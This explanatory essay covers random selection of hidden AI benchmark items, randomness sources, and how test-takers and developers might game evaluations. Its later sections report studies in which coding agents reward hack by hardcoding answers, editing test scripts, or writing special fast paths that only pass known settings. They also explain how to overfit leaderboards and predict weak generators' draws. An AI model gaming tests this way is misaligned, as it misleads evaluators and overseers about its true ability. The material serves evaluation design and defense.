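# Randomness sources for selecting hidden AI test items

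## What does it mean to choose hidden test items at random?

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, define a benchmark as one or more datasets paired with a metric, which a research community adopts as its common way of comparing methods. The dataset is usually a list of questions or tasks, called items, each with some way of marking the answer. An evaluator gives the items to a model, marks the answers and reports a figure such as the percentage correct. The items stand in for a far larger range of tasks, so the score is useful only if the model does about as well on that range as it did on the items.

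Training on the items breaks that link most directly. A developer may do this deliberately, or may just scrape a part of the web where somebody has posted the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a neat way of catching it: ask a model one question from a benchmark, then let it carry on writing after it has answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, carried on with other questions from the same benchmark, complete with answers, although none of them appeared in its input. Over the whole experiment it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, in one case down to a typo. When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last among the four models they compared. (That is a harsh correction, since the model might have solved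 some of those items honestly.)

A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark without training on its items, by training on similar items or fitting the model to the answer format. A sign of this is a score that drops when the tasks are changed slightly. On 89 programming tasks in the same study, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of versions with changed requirements or starting code. Some of that gap may be because the new versions are harder.

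The choice of items can also bias a test. Suppose models A and B can each solve half of all tasks, and the test's maker keeps only tasks that A solves and B fails. A then scores 100% and B scores zero, even though they are equally good. Wohnig and colleagues use this example to criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark whose organisers kept only questions that five chosen models got wrong. This puts those five at a disadvantage against any newcomer.

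The common defence against training and tuning is to hide the items, but many well-known benchmarks still don't. In *Every lab quotes the same benchmarks. How many can you train on?*, CodeSOTA counts 33 of 47 benchmarks that leading labs cite as fully open, answers included. CodeSOTA sells private tests, so it has an interest in a high count. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models on Australian clinical policy, describes its method openly and publishes 30 items but holds back 112. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks in general keep their content private and publish their design, meaning what the test should measure and the evidence that it does so. The makers of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, already do much the same.

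Hiding test items doesn't correct a biased choice of items, though, and makes the bias harder to notice. One remedy is to choose the items at random. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, did this on a large scale for a safety benchmark. They randomly split 24,000 prompts meant to provoke dangerous or illegal answers into 12,000 for developers to practise on and 12,000 confidential ones for official grades. Developers could then practise on prompts very similar to those in the official test without practising on the test itself. An evaluator can go further and randomly draw a new set of items for every test from the item bank, the full set of items. How much gaming this prevents has to be measured, as the next section discusses.

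### One draw from start to finish

Take a bank of six items, A to F, from which an evaluator wants three.

The evaluator first fixes which items are in the bank and their order. The order matters because the random numbers refer to positions in the list, so an evaluator who can reorder the items after seeing the numbers can select any items they want. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes an evaluation programme that locks its core set before each run and aims to keep 65% of its prompts the same from one cycle to the next so that scores remain comparable.

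Next the evaluator obtains a seed, the starting value for the draw. It could be the record of 256 coin flips, a number from a public website, or just the number 42. Drawing from a large bank takes more random numbers than a seed contains, so the evaluator uses a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a short seed into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so anyone with the seed, the algorithm and the ordered bank can repeat the draw exactly.

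Now comes the shuffle. The usual method is the one that Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates published in 1938 for use with pencil and paper; computers run a slightly later version that swaps items in place. Pick a random position among those still open, swap its item with the item in the last open position, and close that last position. Repeat until one item remains. With only six items a die can replace the seed and the generator:

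| Open positions | Roll | Swap | Items still open | Items settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 2 | B with F | A F C D E | B |
| 1–5 | 6 (ignored), then 4 | D with E | A F C E | D B |
| 1–4 | 1 | A with E | E F C | A D B |
| 1–3 | 3 | C stays put | E F | C A D B |
| 1–2 | 1 | E with F | F | E C A D B |

The evaluator wanted three items, so the shuffle can stop after the third row, with B, D and A selected. Those three rows had 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 equally likely outcomes. Any three items can appear in six different orders, so each of the 20 possible trios has a 6/120, or one in 20, chance of being selected.

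Ignoring the 6 in the second row keeps every open position equally likely. Suppose instead that a roll beyond the last open position wrapped round, so that a 6 counted as a 1. Position 1 would then have two chances in six on that roll, and every other position would have one. Under this rule, item A would land in the final trio 63% of the time instead of 50%. Programmers make the same mistake when they reduce a large random number to a small range by taking the remainder after division.

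The evaluator then tests the model on the three drawn items. Between the draw and the test, nobody who could still change the model should learn the items, so careful procedures include a freeze, after which the developer may no longer alter the system. Truong and colleagues point out that testing a commercial model over the internet also reveals the items, because the evaluator has to send the full text of each one to the company that runs the model, and the company may keep a log.

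Afterwards the evaluator must decide what to do with B, D and A. Wohnig and colleagues propose replacing a fixed fraction of the bank each round and allowing retired items to be released for research, provided that published items never count towards a score again. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) suggests an embargo before release, such as one evaluation cycle. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, keeps its test set private and publishes only examples outside the live test, on the grounds that contamination can sometimes be detected but never undone.

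In a related design, the seed generates new items instead of selecting existing ones. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) stores no hidden items. A program takes a public engineering problem and uses a private seed to redraw its numbers (network parameters, load profiles, the location of a fault). If a reference solver can't solve the new version, or the solution fails further checks, the program draws again. *QEncodeBench* (2026), a test of quantum programming, generates its fixed and fresh items from separate ranges of seeds so that scores on the two can be compared. One model with its reasoning mode on scored 45.4% on the fixed items and 52.4% on the fresh ones, so there was no sign that it had memorised the fixed items.

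Keeping the seed secret matters more when a public program generates the test items, because anyone with the seed can run the program and reproduce the whole test. If the seed only picks items from a bank, someone who steals it learns the positions of the chosen items but still needs the bank to see them.

### Where the random numbers come from

Two kinds of algorithm can expand a seed. An ordinary pseudorandom generator, included in most programming languages, produces output with the right statistics for simulations and games. A cryptographic generator must also produce output that no feasible computation can predict without the seed. McKay (2026), in slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the seed and the generator's internal state among the things that must stay secret.

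A physical source, such as dice, a circuit that reads electronic noise or a detector that times radioactive decay, takes its values from a physical process. *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025) includes the last two among its examples.

Certified randomness is output that has passed a test for fresh randomness that is valid even if nobody trusts the device that produced it. One such test, the Bell test, measures pairs of entangled photons at separate stations and looks for correlations too strong to come from results fixed beforehand. The Quantum Insider's *NIST-led Team Uses Quantum Mechanics to Make a Factory For Random Numbers* announces CURBy, a public service that NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder built on this principle. It produces 512 bits per run.

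A randomness beacon is a public service that issues a new random value on a fixed schedule. The value should be unpredictable before its release, and anyone should be able to check it afterwards. The design in NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* releases 512 bits at a time, for instance once a minute, and gives each batch an index, a time stamp and a signature.

A commitment is a published value that fixes some data without revealing it. It supplies no randomness, but it is often used with a source that does. The evaluator can publish a commitment to the item bank before the seed exists, then open all or part of it afterward to show that nothing has changed. A later section explains how commitments and beacons work together.

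### Uniform, unpredictable, verifiable

People tend to use "random" for three properties, and a draw can have one without the others. A draw is uniform if every subset of the chosen size is equally likely. It is unpredictable if nobody can know the result in advance, and verifiable if outsiders can check afterwards that the evaluator followed the announced procedure.

*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing machine translation into two languages of the Ovambo people, shows how a draw can be both verifiable and predictable. Its designers will mark 180 of 600 items as "blind", and they have published the seed for the split, which is 42. Anyone with the data and the code can confirm that the seed produces that split, and can also work out which items are blind. The designers know this but will still publish the data, relying on developers' promises not to look.

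If an evaluator rolls dice in a locked office, the draw may be uniform and unpredictable, but outsiders have only the evaluator's word for that. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) describe the problem as "nobody else saw the coin" in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*.

A draw can also be unpredictable and verifiable without being uniform. If the evaluator films the dice and announces the wrap-round rule in advance, every viewer can confirm that the evaluator applied the rule correctly, but item A still has a 63% chance of being selected.

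Min-entropy is a standard measure of unpredictability. It depends only on the probability of the most likely outcome, because that is the outcome a cheat would guess. If that probability is *p*, the min-entropy is −log₂ *p* bits. For 20 equally likely trios, it is about 4.3 bits. If one trio comes up half the time, it falls to 1 bit, even if the other 19 are equally likely.

No ordinary seed can make the selection strictly uniform. There are about 2⁴⁶⁴ ways to choose 100 items from 1,000, but a 256-bit seed has only 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so most subsets can never be chosen. This does no harm with a cryptographic generator, because nobody without the seed can tell its selections from uniformly random ones.

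None of these properties is the same as being representative. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) chose its public sample without randomness. It ranked the original prompts within groups of similar difficulty by how well each separates strong models from weak ones, took the top fifth, and added three variants of each. The resulting 112 prompts rank models almost exactly as the full 544 do, with a correlation of 0.97. This method is sensible for choosing public items but would be poor for choosing hidden ones, because a developer who could estimate the ranking could guess the selection.

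### Who might cheat

The most important property depends on whom the evaluator or the public has reason to distrust. A threat model specifies who might cheat, what they know, and what they can do and when.

The developer has an obvious motive to learn the hidden items before the freeze, because it gains from a high score and could train on them. It might predict the seed, pay somebody for the list, or read the logs of an earlier test.

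The tested system can cheat even when its developer is honest. Many models now work as agents, which run programs and open files, and an agent may find the seed or the answer key on the test machine. Trashchenkov warns that an agent with access to files could find the marking program and grade itself against it. He believes a written instruction not to do so gives no protection, so he removes the answers from each task and runs the agent in a sandbox without access to the marking code.

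An evaluator, too, may want a partner's model to do well or a rival's to fail. An evaluator who draws the items in private can cheat by grinding, which means making many draws and keeping only the one with the preferred result. If three items are drawn from six, getting the trio A, B, D takes 20 attempts on average, which a computer can make in an instant. Each draw is uniform, so no statistical test of the random numbers would reveal anything wrong. NIST says one aim of its beacon work is to stop auditors from biasing selections "or being accused of it". Avoiding such accusations is a good reason for an honest evaluator to want a draw that others can check.

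Finally, the operator of a beacon that supplies the randomness could see a value before releasing it, or could choose the value. An intruder on the operator's computers could do the same. Nick Sullivan, head of cryptography at the internet company Cloudflare, told Verdict that beacons under a single operator had been a target for hackers. His remedy was the League of Entropy, a group of organisations that jointly produce each value.

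One organisation can fill several of these roles. A developer that tests its own model with a seed from its own servers is developer, evaluator and supplier, so outsiders have to take the entire draw on trust.

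## How much gaming does an unpredictable draw prevent?

Suppose an evaluator draws 500 test items from a bank of 10,000, and the developer's model can solve 60% of the bank without preparation. The developer has obtained the bank but can prepare the model for only 500 items, which it will then always answer correctly.

If the developer knows the draw, it prepares the 500 items on the test, and the model scores 100%. If it doesn't, it has to pick 500 items blindly. Each has a 5% chance of appearing on the test, so on average 25 of them do. The model gets those 25 right, plus 60% of the other 475, which makes 310 out of 500, or 62%. The number of prepared items on the test will almost always be between 11 and 39, for a gain of one to three points.

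The source of the random numbers doesn't affect this result, provided each item has a 5% chance of selection as far as the developer can tell while preparing. Dice, a cryptographic generator with a secret seed, a beacon value released after the freeze and a certified quantum device all give 62%, and no source can lower that figure.

The gain is 40 points multiplied by the share of the bank that the developer has prepared, whatever the length of the test. With 500 prepared items in a bank of only 1,000, the model would score 80%. With the whole bank prepared, it would score 100% on any draw. This case is realistic because language models memorise easily (the Baidu model in the previous section reproduced nearly all of HumanEval). An unpredictable draw therefore helps only if something else limits preparation, usually the fact that the developer has seen only part of the bank.

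### Training for the kind of task

A developer can also train on similar items, such as English multiple-choice questions on law in general, and the whole bank then becomes easier. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, ask whether a random draw can discourage this too. Their game concerns tasks, meaning measures of performance such as accuracy on a certain kind of question, and the problem they describe would exist even if no item ever leaked. (Formally, a task can be as small as a single prompt.)

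The game has one evaluator and one developer. Each knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and the developer may know some that the evaluator doesn't. Every task has a weight for its importance, for instance how often people need it. The evaluator wants a model with a high weighted average over all tasks, including those it can't test. There are three moves:

1. The evaluator publishes its scoring rule and its method of picking tasks.
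2. The developer sees both and chooses a model.
3. The evaluator makes the draw and publishes the score. The developer's payoff is the score, and the evaluator's is the weighted average over all tasks.

Suppose the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, and the developer builds whichever model does best on it, ignoring everything else. Truong and colleagues prove that if the list leaves anything out, there is a case where this model is worse than the best possible one. To construct the case, they take a model that isn't the best on the list and add an unlisted task where it does so well that it is the best model for society overall. The developer still has no reason to build it. The proof shows that a fixed list can fail, but not how badly a typical list does.

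Now let the evaluator draw one task at random from those it holds, after the developer has settled on a model. The developer doesn't know which tasks the evaluator holds. Its best choice is the model with the highest average over the tasks it thinks the evaluator might hold, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Compared with the best possible model, the loss to society is then at most

4*B* × TV(*μ*, *π*)

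where *μ* stands for the true weights and *π* for the developer's beliefs. *B* is the largest possible gap between two models' scores on the same task. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. Say that coding and medicine each deserve a weight of 50%, but the developer expects 70% coding and 30% medicine. The distance is half of 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.2. If scores run from 0 to 1, the loss is at most 0.8, which is a weak guarantee given that it could never exceed 1 anyway. (A slightly tighter proof gives 2*B* instead of 4*B*, and so 0.4.) The bound is useful mainly when the developer's expectations are nearly right. If they are exactly right, the loss is zero.

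So most of the benefit depends on what the developer believes, and the random draw contributes less than it seems to. A model's expected score on a random draw equals its average score over the whole bank, so a developer that knows the entire bank will build the same model as if the evaluator had published the bank and tested on all of it. An unpredictable draw makes the developer prepare for the whole bank instead of a small part, but only uncertainty about what is in the bank can make it prepare for anything more.

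For that to happen, the developer has to believe that the evaluator might test things it doesn't actually test. A developer might believe this of a new evaluator with a broad remit, but probably not of one that has published ten rounds of English multiple-choice questions. Truong and colleagues concede that developers' beliefs are "not always measurable or consistent".

They also assume that the developer cares only about its average score. Truong and colleagues' paper on private benchmarks discusses an economic model by Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, in which an employer hides how it will weight different parts of a job. Hiding the weights can work better than any scheme that discloses them if workers dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the employer does. But a start-up that needs one spectacular result may like risk, and could sensibly build a narrow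 model and hope for a lucky draw.

*Leaderboard Incentives* models a game in which several competing developers can each inflate their scores with benchmark-specific training. A two-point gain can decide which of two close rivals ranks first, even though it would hardly matter to a developer with no competitors.

### Precision against secrecy

A test with one task gives a very noisy score. If the evaluator draws *k* tasks from the *N* it holds, the variance of the average score is

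(*σ*² / *k*) × (*N* − *k*) / (*N* − 1)

where *σ*² is the variance of the scores on single tasks. The same formula works for items. In the 10,000-item bank, where the model gets 60% of items right, *σ*² is 0.24. A test with one item has a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, and a test with 500 has one of 2.1. The two points that a developer gains from blind preparation are thus about as large as the luck of the draw. (A later section looks at how much the draw changed results in solver competitions.)

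A larger draw also reveals more tasks to the developer. Truong and colleagues extend the game to many rounds, where the developer sees the *k* drawn tasks after each round and updates its beliefs. After *t* rounds, the loss is at most 4*B* × *kt* / (*kt* + *F*), where *F* is the number of all tasks that matter. With 10,000 tasks and 500 per round, the fraction *kt* / (*kt* + *F*) is about 5% after one round and 20% after five. The bound passes *B* in the seventh round, and because no loss can be larger than *B*, the theorem guarantees nothing from then on.

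The slow start depends on the generous assumptions that the developer begins with exactly the right beliefs and holds them as firmly as if it had already seen *F* tasks. If its initial beliefs carried the weight of only 100 tasks, the fraction would reach 500/600, or 83%, after a single round. The loss needn't grow in the long run if the evaluator's tasks represent everything that matters, because learning their pattern would then teach the developer the right priorities. But most evaluators' tasks are lopsided, which makes learning their pattern a danger.

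Truong and colleagues' proposed remedy is to keep widening the test. Each round, the evaluator finds a neglected kind of task, perhaps from users' complaints or an audit, and moves a fraction *ρ* of the test's weight towards it. At *ρ* = 0.1, about 12% of the original bias remains after 20 rounds, plus some error because no correction is perfect. Real evaluators may be much slower. HELM, Stanford's public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

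They also derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round. For 10,000 tasks with *σ*² = 0.24 and *ρ* = 0.1, it gives about 16 tasks, which would mean a standard deviation of 12 points, more than most leaderboards could tolerate. The formula weights a unit of variance and a unit of misalignment equally, but an evaluator who has to distinguish close rivals would weight them differently.

To test the theory, Truong and colleagues ran a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They estimated eight underlying skills, and how much each question relies on each skill, from the answers of 48 AI test takers to 13,542 questions. They used 400 questions as the full set of tasks. The evaluator knew about only four of the skills, which left it with 90 questions. The simulated developer had a fixed budget of ability to divide among all eight.

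In a single round with a random draw, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had sampled enough questions came close to the best possible model. With a published list, the developer fell short however long the list was. Over 200 rounds without any correction, misalignment kept growing, and it grew faster with larger draws. With the correction parameter *ρ* at 0.1 or 0.2, misalignment rose, peaked and then fell. Total misalignment over the 200 rounds ranged from below 0.1 under the best settings to nearly 8 under some of the worst, which combined large draws with hardly any correction. A total of 8 is about 0.04 per round, while the simulated models' usefulness was roughly between 0.25 and 0.55 on the same scale. The formula for the best draw size was only moderately accurate. It gave 10 tasks where 3 worked best in the simulation, and 12 where 34 worked best, although in the second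 case a wide range of sizes did almost equally well.

The simulated developer was built to follow the theory, so the experiment can test the mathematics but not whether real developers would react this way. The experiment also used single questions as tasks, so it isn't direct evidence about broad kinds of work.

### Every known draw wears out the bank

Single items stop being useful sooner than kinds of task do, because a developer that has seen an item can memorise the answer. Suppose the evaluator independently draws 5% of the bank for every round, and the developer learns the drawn items after each round. The probability that an item has not been drawn after *r* rounds is 0.95^*r*. The last column of the table gives the score that a model with a true ability of 60% would get on the next draw if its developer had prepared it for every item seen so far.

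| Rounds already held | Share of the bank the developer has seen | Expected score in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | 5% | 62% |
| 5 | 23% | 69% |
| 10 | 40% | 76% |
| 20 | 64% | 86% |
| 50 | 92% | 97% |

Every one of these draws can be perfectly unpredictable. The developer doesn't need to know which items come next, because it has already seen most of them. (How it sees them, for instance through the logs of a commercial model, is the subject of a later section.)

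An evaluator can avoid the problem by never using an item twice, but the bank is then empty after 20 rounds. If the evaluator writes 500 new items each round to replace the 500 it used, the bank lasts indefinitely.

The developer's advantage also depends on which items the evaluator replaces. Suppose the evaluator still writes 500 new items per round but uses them to replace 500 items chosen at random from the whole bank. Most of the items it removes will be ones the developer has never seen or saw long ago, and most of the recently exposed ones will stay. In the long run, the developer will know 49% of the bank at the start of each round, and its model will score about 79%. Retiring the used items instead requires no more new items and lowers the score to 60%, but successive tests then have no items in common to keep their scores comparable.

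### Why a random holdout misses much cheating

Programming tests offer direct evidence on random hidden items, because an evaluator can show an AI agent some of a problem's test cases and hold back the rest. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) did this in *EVILGENIE* with 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. They held back a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. The agent could read and edit the remaining cases and the script that ran them, so it could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or by changing the tests. Gabor and colleagues call such cheating reward hacking.

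Gabor and colleagues expected a cheating program to pass the visible cases and fail the hidden ones. Across three coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 14 solutions did so. Seven were cheats, and three used a heuristic, a shortcut that works on many inputs without solving the problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow for a large hidden case or missed an unusual one. They concluded that the hidden cases improved detection only minimally. A language model that read each program and judged whether it was a cheat did better. GPT-5, used as the judge, missed none of the known cheats on clearly stated problems and raised one false alarm.

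The results for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, help explain why. On the 145 clearly stated problems, it submitted about 30 heuristic solutions. About 24 of them failed the visible cases, so the hidden cases weren't needed to catch them. Of the six that passed, three also passed the hidden cases. One heuristic program solved small inputs properly but printed 0 for all large ones, guessing that 0 was usually right. When such a guess holds for most visible cases, it will probably hold for most hidden ones too, because a random split makes the two sets alike.

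The hidden cases did work against plain memorisation. No agent that cheated on a clearly stated problem passed all of them, except one that edited the test script but had also solved the problem. This agrees with the 10,000-item example, where an unpredictable draw defeats preparation for particular items but does nothing against a trick that works across the bank. However, the set used to compare the judges contained only 12 confirmed cases of reward hacking, and Gabor and colleagues warn that contest problems are probably easier to judge than large programs.

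Hidden tests that deliberately differ from the visible ones can catch more gaming. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models speed up small programs for graphics chips, and nobody asked them to cheat. In each round a model proposed a new version, and a script kept it if it ran faster on a few known settings. At the end Gallego ran the winner once on a setting the model had never been measured on, such as a larger input or a different kind of arithmetic. Of 53 versions that had become faster on the known settings, 16 did not keep the improvement on the hidden one. Two of the 16 failed only because the hardware was already at its limit. In one of the worse cases, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a special fast path for the one value that all the known settings shared. The program ran eight times faster on those settings but 10% slower than the original on the hidden one.

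For three of the problems, the instructions mistakenly revealed the hidden setting. In four cases, a model wrote a separate fast path for that setting and passed. When Gallego removed the setting from the instructions and ran the search again, all four fast paths disappeared. He concludes that hidden tests stay valid only if nobody discloses what they vary and there are too many possibilities to list. A secret choice between two standard settings protects very little, because a model can prepare for both, just as a developer can prepare for every item in a small bank.

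### Learning the test from its scores

A developer can also overfit to hidden items without seeing any of them. It submits a model, looks at the score, changes something and submits again. Some changes raise the score only because they happen to suit these items.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) how large the effect can be, using data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random binary label, so no method could truly predict the label more than half the time. Their simulated analyst kept 500 attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets, combined them, and reported over 63% accuracy on the same held-out examples.

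Their solution, the reusable holdout, limits what the analyst learns from the held-out data. The analyst submits a result from the training data, and an algorithm compares it with the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, the analyst learns only that. If they don't, the analyst gets the held-out figure with some random noise added, and this uses up part of a fixed budget. In the coin-flip experiment, the method stopped the overfitting. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applied a similar idea to competitions, with a leaderboard that changes only when a submission clearly beats the previous best.

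In ordinary research, the problem seems to be milder than the theory allows. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents develop models on eight datasets. Agents that learned only whether each attempt had beaten the best so far did as well as agents that saw full scores. Most of the successful strategies could also be summarised in 32 tokens (a few words' worth of text) for a new agent to reproduce, and so short a summary has little room for quirks of the test data. But when the researchers gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the result on those data was more than 10% better than on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

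A determined developer can game a leaderboard using only the scores it reports, especially if they are detailed. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random "routers", programs that send each question to one of two existing models. They then used the leaderboard's feedback to combine the routers by majority vote. When the leaderboard reported only new overall records, the combined router came first on the reused items but not on fresh ones in an average of 48% of trials. This rose to 95% when the leaderboard gave per-task results for every router that no earlier one had beaten on every task. The attack took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, so a strict limit on submissions would stop it. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the same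 weakness affects normal development.

A fresh draw for every submission also helps here. Gallego proves that scores can rise falsely by on the order of √(*b*/*N*), where *b* is the number of bits of feedback and *N* is the number of items the feedback is based on. If all submissions are tested on the same 500 items, *N* is 500. If each is tested on a new draw from the bank, the developer can learn only about the bank as a whole, so *N* is 10,000. For the same amount of feedback, the possible inflation is then about 4.5 times smaller.

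In *CapBencher*, Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane (2026) randomize the answer key rather than the selection of items. They rewrite each question to have several acceptable answers, then pick one at random as the only answer that scores. For example, a question may tell the model to solve a sum and then either add or subtract 1. Even a perfect model will match that key only half the time, so a score clearly above 50% means that the model has somehow learned the key.

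Ishida and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a program that repeatedly merged three existing models and kept the mixtures that scored best. The three models scored between 39.9% and 41.0%. The merged model reached 56.5%, although the program received only overall scores and never an answer. The cap doesn't prevent this overfitting, and reveals it only when a score exceeds the cap. A weak model whose score is gamed from 20% to 45% would go undetected, so for such cases they propose an additional check by a trusted party with access to the true answers. The method also makes scores noisier, raising the standard deviation of the estimated accuracy on GSM8K from 1.1 to 2.7 points.

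The alarm works only while the random choices stay secret. Ishida and colleagues give Python's standard random library, an ordinary pseudorandom generator, as an example of how to make them. A developer that could reconstruct the library's output would know which answer to give each question and could stay just below the cap.

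## Can a model work out the next draw from a pseudorandom generator?

Python's standard random library, the one in Ishida and colleagues' example, uses a generator called the Mersenne Twister. Its output looks random enough for almost any simulation, but anyone who sees enough of it can calculate the rest. A developer who knows the order of the bank and the items in past draws has seen some of this output, because each item's position comes from one of the generator's numbers. How well the developer can predict later draws from it depends mostly on the algorithm and the length of the seed.

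### Solving a linear congruential generator

The linear congruential generator, one of the oldest and simplest designs, makes each number from the one before it:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = (*a* × *x*ₜ + *c*) mod *m*

Here "mod *m*" means the remainder after division by *m*. The multiplier *a*, the increment *c* and the modulus *m* stay fixed, and the seed is the starting value *x*₀.

Suppose an evaluator sets *m* = 16, *a* = 5 and *c* = 3 to pick from a bank of 16 items, numbered 0 to 15. With a seed of 4, the first step gives 5 × 4 + 3 = 23, which leaves a remainder of 7, so item 7 comes up first. Carrying on gives

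7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4

and then the sequence repeats. Every item comes up exactly once per cycle, so the generator favours none of them.

A developer who knows that *m* is 16 but not *a*, *c* or the seed needs only the first three items to work out the next. Subtracting one step of the formula from the next cancels *c*, so the second difference is *a* times the first. The differences here are 6 − 7 = −1 and 1 − 6 = −5, so *a* is 5. The first step then gives *c* = 6 − 35 = −29, which is 3 modulo 16. The next item is therefore 5 × 1 + 3 = 8. Three numbers are always enough if *m* is a power of two and the generator produces every possible value, and the calculation is hardly longer for a modulus of 2⁶⁴.

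Hiding the modulus *m* doesn't help much. If *d*₀, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are successive differences, *d*₁² − *d*₀*d*₂ is always a multiple of *m*. The first six items above give 32, 64 and 16, whose greatest common divisor is 16.

The last digits are even easier to predict. The sequence alternates between odd and even numbers, and the remainders after division by 4 repeat 3, 2, 1, 0. In general, when the modulus *m* is a power of two and the generator has its full cycle, the *k*-th lowest binary digit repeats every 2ᵏ steps. An evaluator who uses remainders to pick from a bank of 1,024 items will therefore get the same positions in the same order every 1,024 picks, even with a modulus of 2³².

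A predictable generator can still pass statistical tests. Tao, Doshi and colleagues note in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) that a linear congruential generator with 88 bits of state can pass BigCrush, a demanding set of randomness tests. Such tests look for patterns that would spoil a simulation, but an opponent who knows the formula doesn't need those patterns to predict the next draw.

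### Reading the Mersenne Twister's state

The Mersenne Twister stores 624 numbers of 32 bits each, and its sequence repeats after 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 steps. It computes each new number from those 624, 623 and 227 places back, using only shifts and XOR (an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ). It then scrambles the result with four more shift-and-XOR steps before outputting it.

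The scrambling improves the statistics but hides nothing, because every step is reversible. For example, shifting the eight bits 10110010 three places to the right and XORing the result with the original gives 10100100. The shift moved nothing into the first three places, so the first three bits, 101, are unchanged. XORing them with the next three bits, 001, recovers 100. XORing the first two of those recovered bits, 10, with the last two bits, 00, recovers 10, which completes the original.

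Each complete output therefore reveals one of the 624 stored numbers. After 624 consecutive outputs, the developer has a copy of the generator's entire state and can use it to predict every later output.

A draw of test items reveals less than this. To pick from 10,000 items, Python's library takes 14 bits of an output, and tries again if the value is 10,000 or more. A draw of 500 items reveals at most 7,000 bits of output, while the state has 19,937. Because the generator uses only shifts and XOR, each known bit gives the developer one linear equation in the unknown bits of the state, and the developer needs at least 19,937 equations to solve for all of them. That would take about 1,400 picks, or three such tests, all from one continuous run of the generator. The developer would also need to know the order of the picks and work out where the discarded values fell. Shuffling the items again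 before the test makes this much harder, but if the seed is short, searching for the seed is easier than solving for the state, as shown below.

### What a cryptographic generator adds

ChaCha20, a cipher that also serves as a generator, starts from a grid of sixteen 32-bit words. Eight of them hold a 256-bit key, which is the seed, and the rest hold fixed constants, a counter and a number that distinguishes one use of the key from another. The algorithm mixes the grid for 20 rounds by adding words, XORing them and rotating their bits. Addition carries digits from one place to the next and XOR doesn't, so alternating the two destroys the simple equations that make the Mersenne Twister predictable.

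The 20 rounds alone are reversible, so ChaCha20 adds the starting grid to the mixed one before releasing the 512-bit result. An attacker would have to subtract the starting grid, which contains the key, before running the rounds backwards. To produce the next 512 bits, ChaCha20 increases the counter by one and repeats the process.

HMAC-DRBG, a generator that NIST has standardised, uses a hash function instead. A hash function, such as SHA-256, turns data of any length into a short, scrambled value that nobody knows how to reverse. HMAC hashes a message together with a secret key. The generator keeps a secret key *K* and a value *V*. It replaces *V* with HMAC(*K*, *V*), releases the new *V*, and repeats this until it has enough bits. After each request it also replaces *K*. Someone who later steals *K* and *V* can compute future output but can't recover past draws.

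The property that these designs aim for is next-bit unpredictability. Suppose a program *A* sees the first *i* bits of the output, *b*₁ to *b*ᵢ, and tries to guess the next one. The generator is unpredictable if, for every efficient program and every position *i*,

Pr[*A*(*b*₁ … *b*ᵢ) = *b*ᵢ₊₁] ≤ 1/2 + *ε*

where the probability is over a randomly chosen seed, and *ε* is so small that no realistic amount of repetition would make it useful. (In the formal theory, a program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the seed length, and *ε* must shrink faster than one over any such power.)

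In 1982 Andrew Yao showed that if no efficient program can predict a generator's next bit, the generator's output passes every efficient statistical test. If a program can tell the output from coin flips with an advantage of *δ*, replacing the *ℓ* output bits with coin flips one at a time brings that advantage down to zero. At least one replacement must therefore reduce it by at least *δ*/*ℓ*, and at that position the program can be turned into a predictor of the next bit.

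The same reasoning applies to test items. In the 10,000-item bank from the previous section, 5% of blind guesses at the 500 drawn items are right. A program that studied earlier draws and was right 10% of the time would distinguish the generator from coin flips, because it would be right no more than 5% of the time if coin flips had chosen the items. Such a program would be an attack on the generator, which for ChaCha20 would be a major discovery in cryptography.

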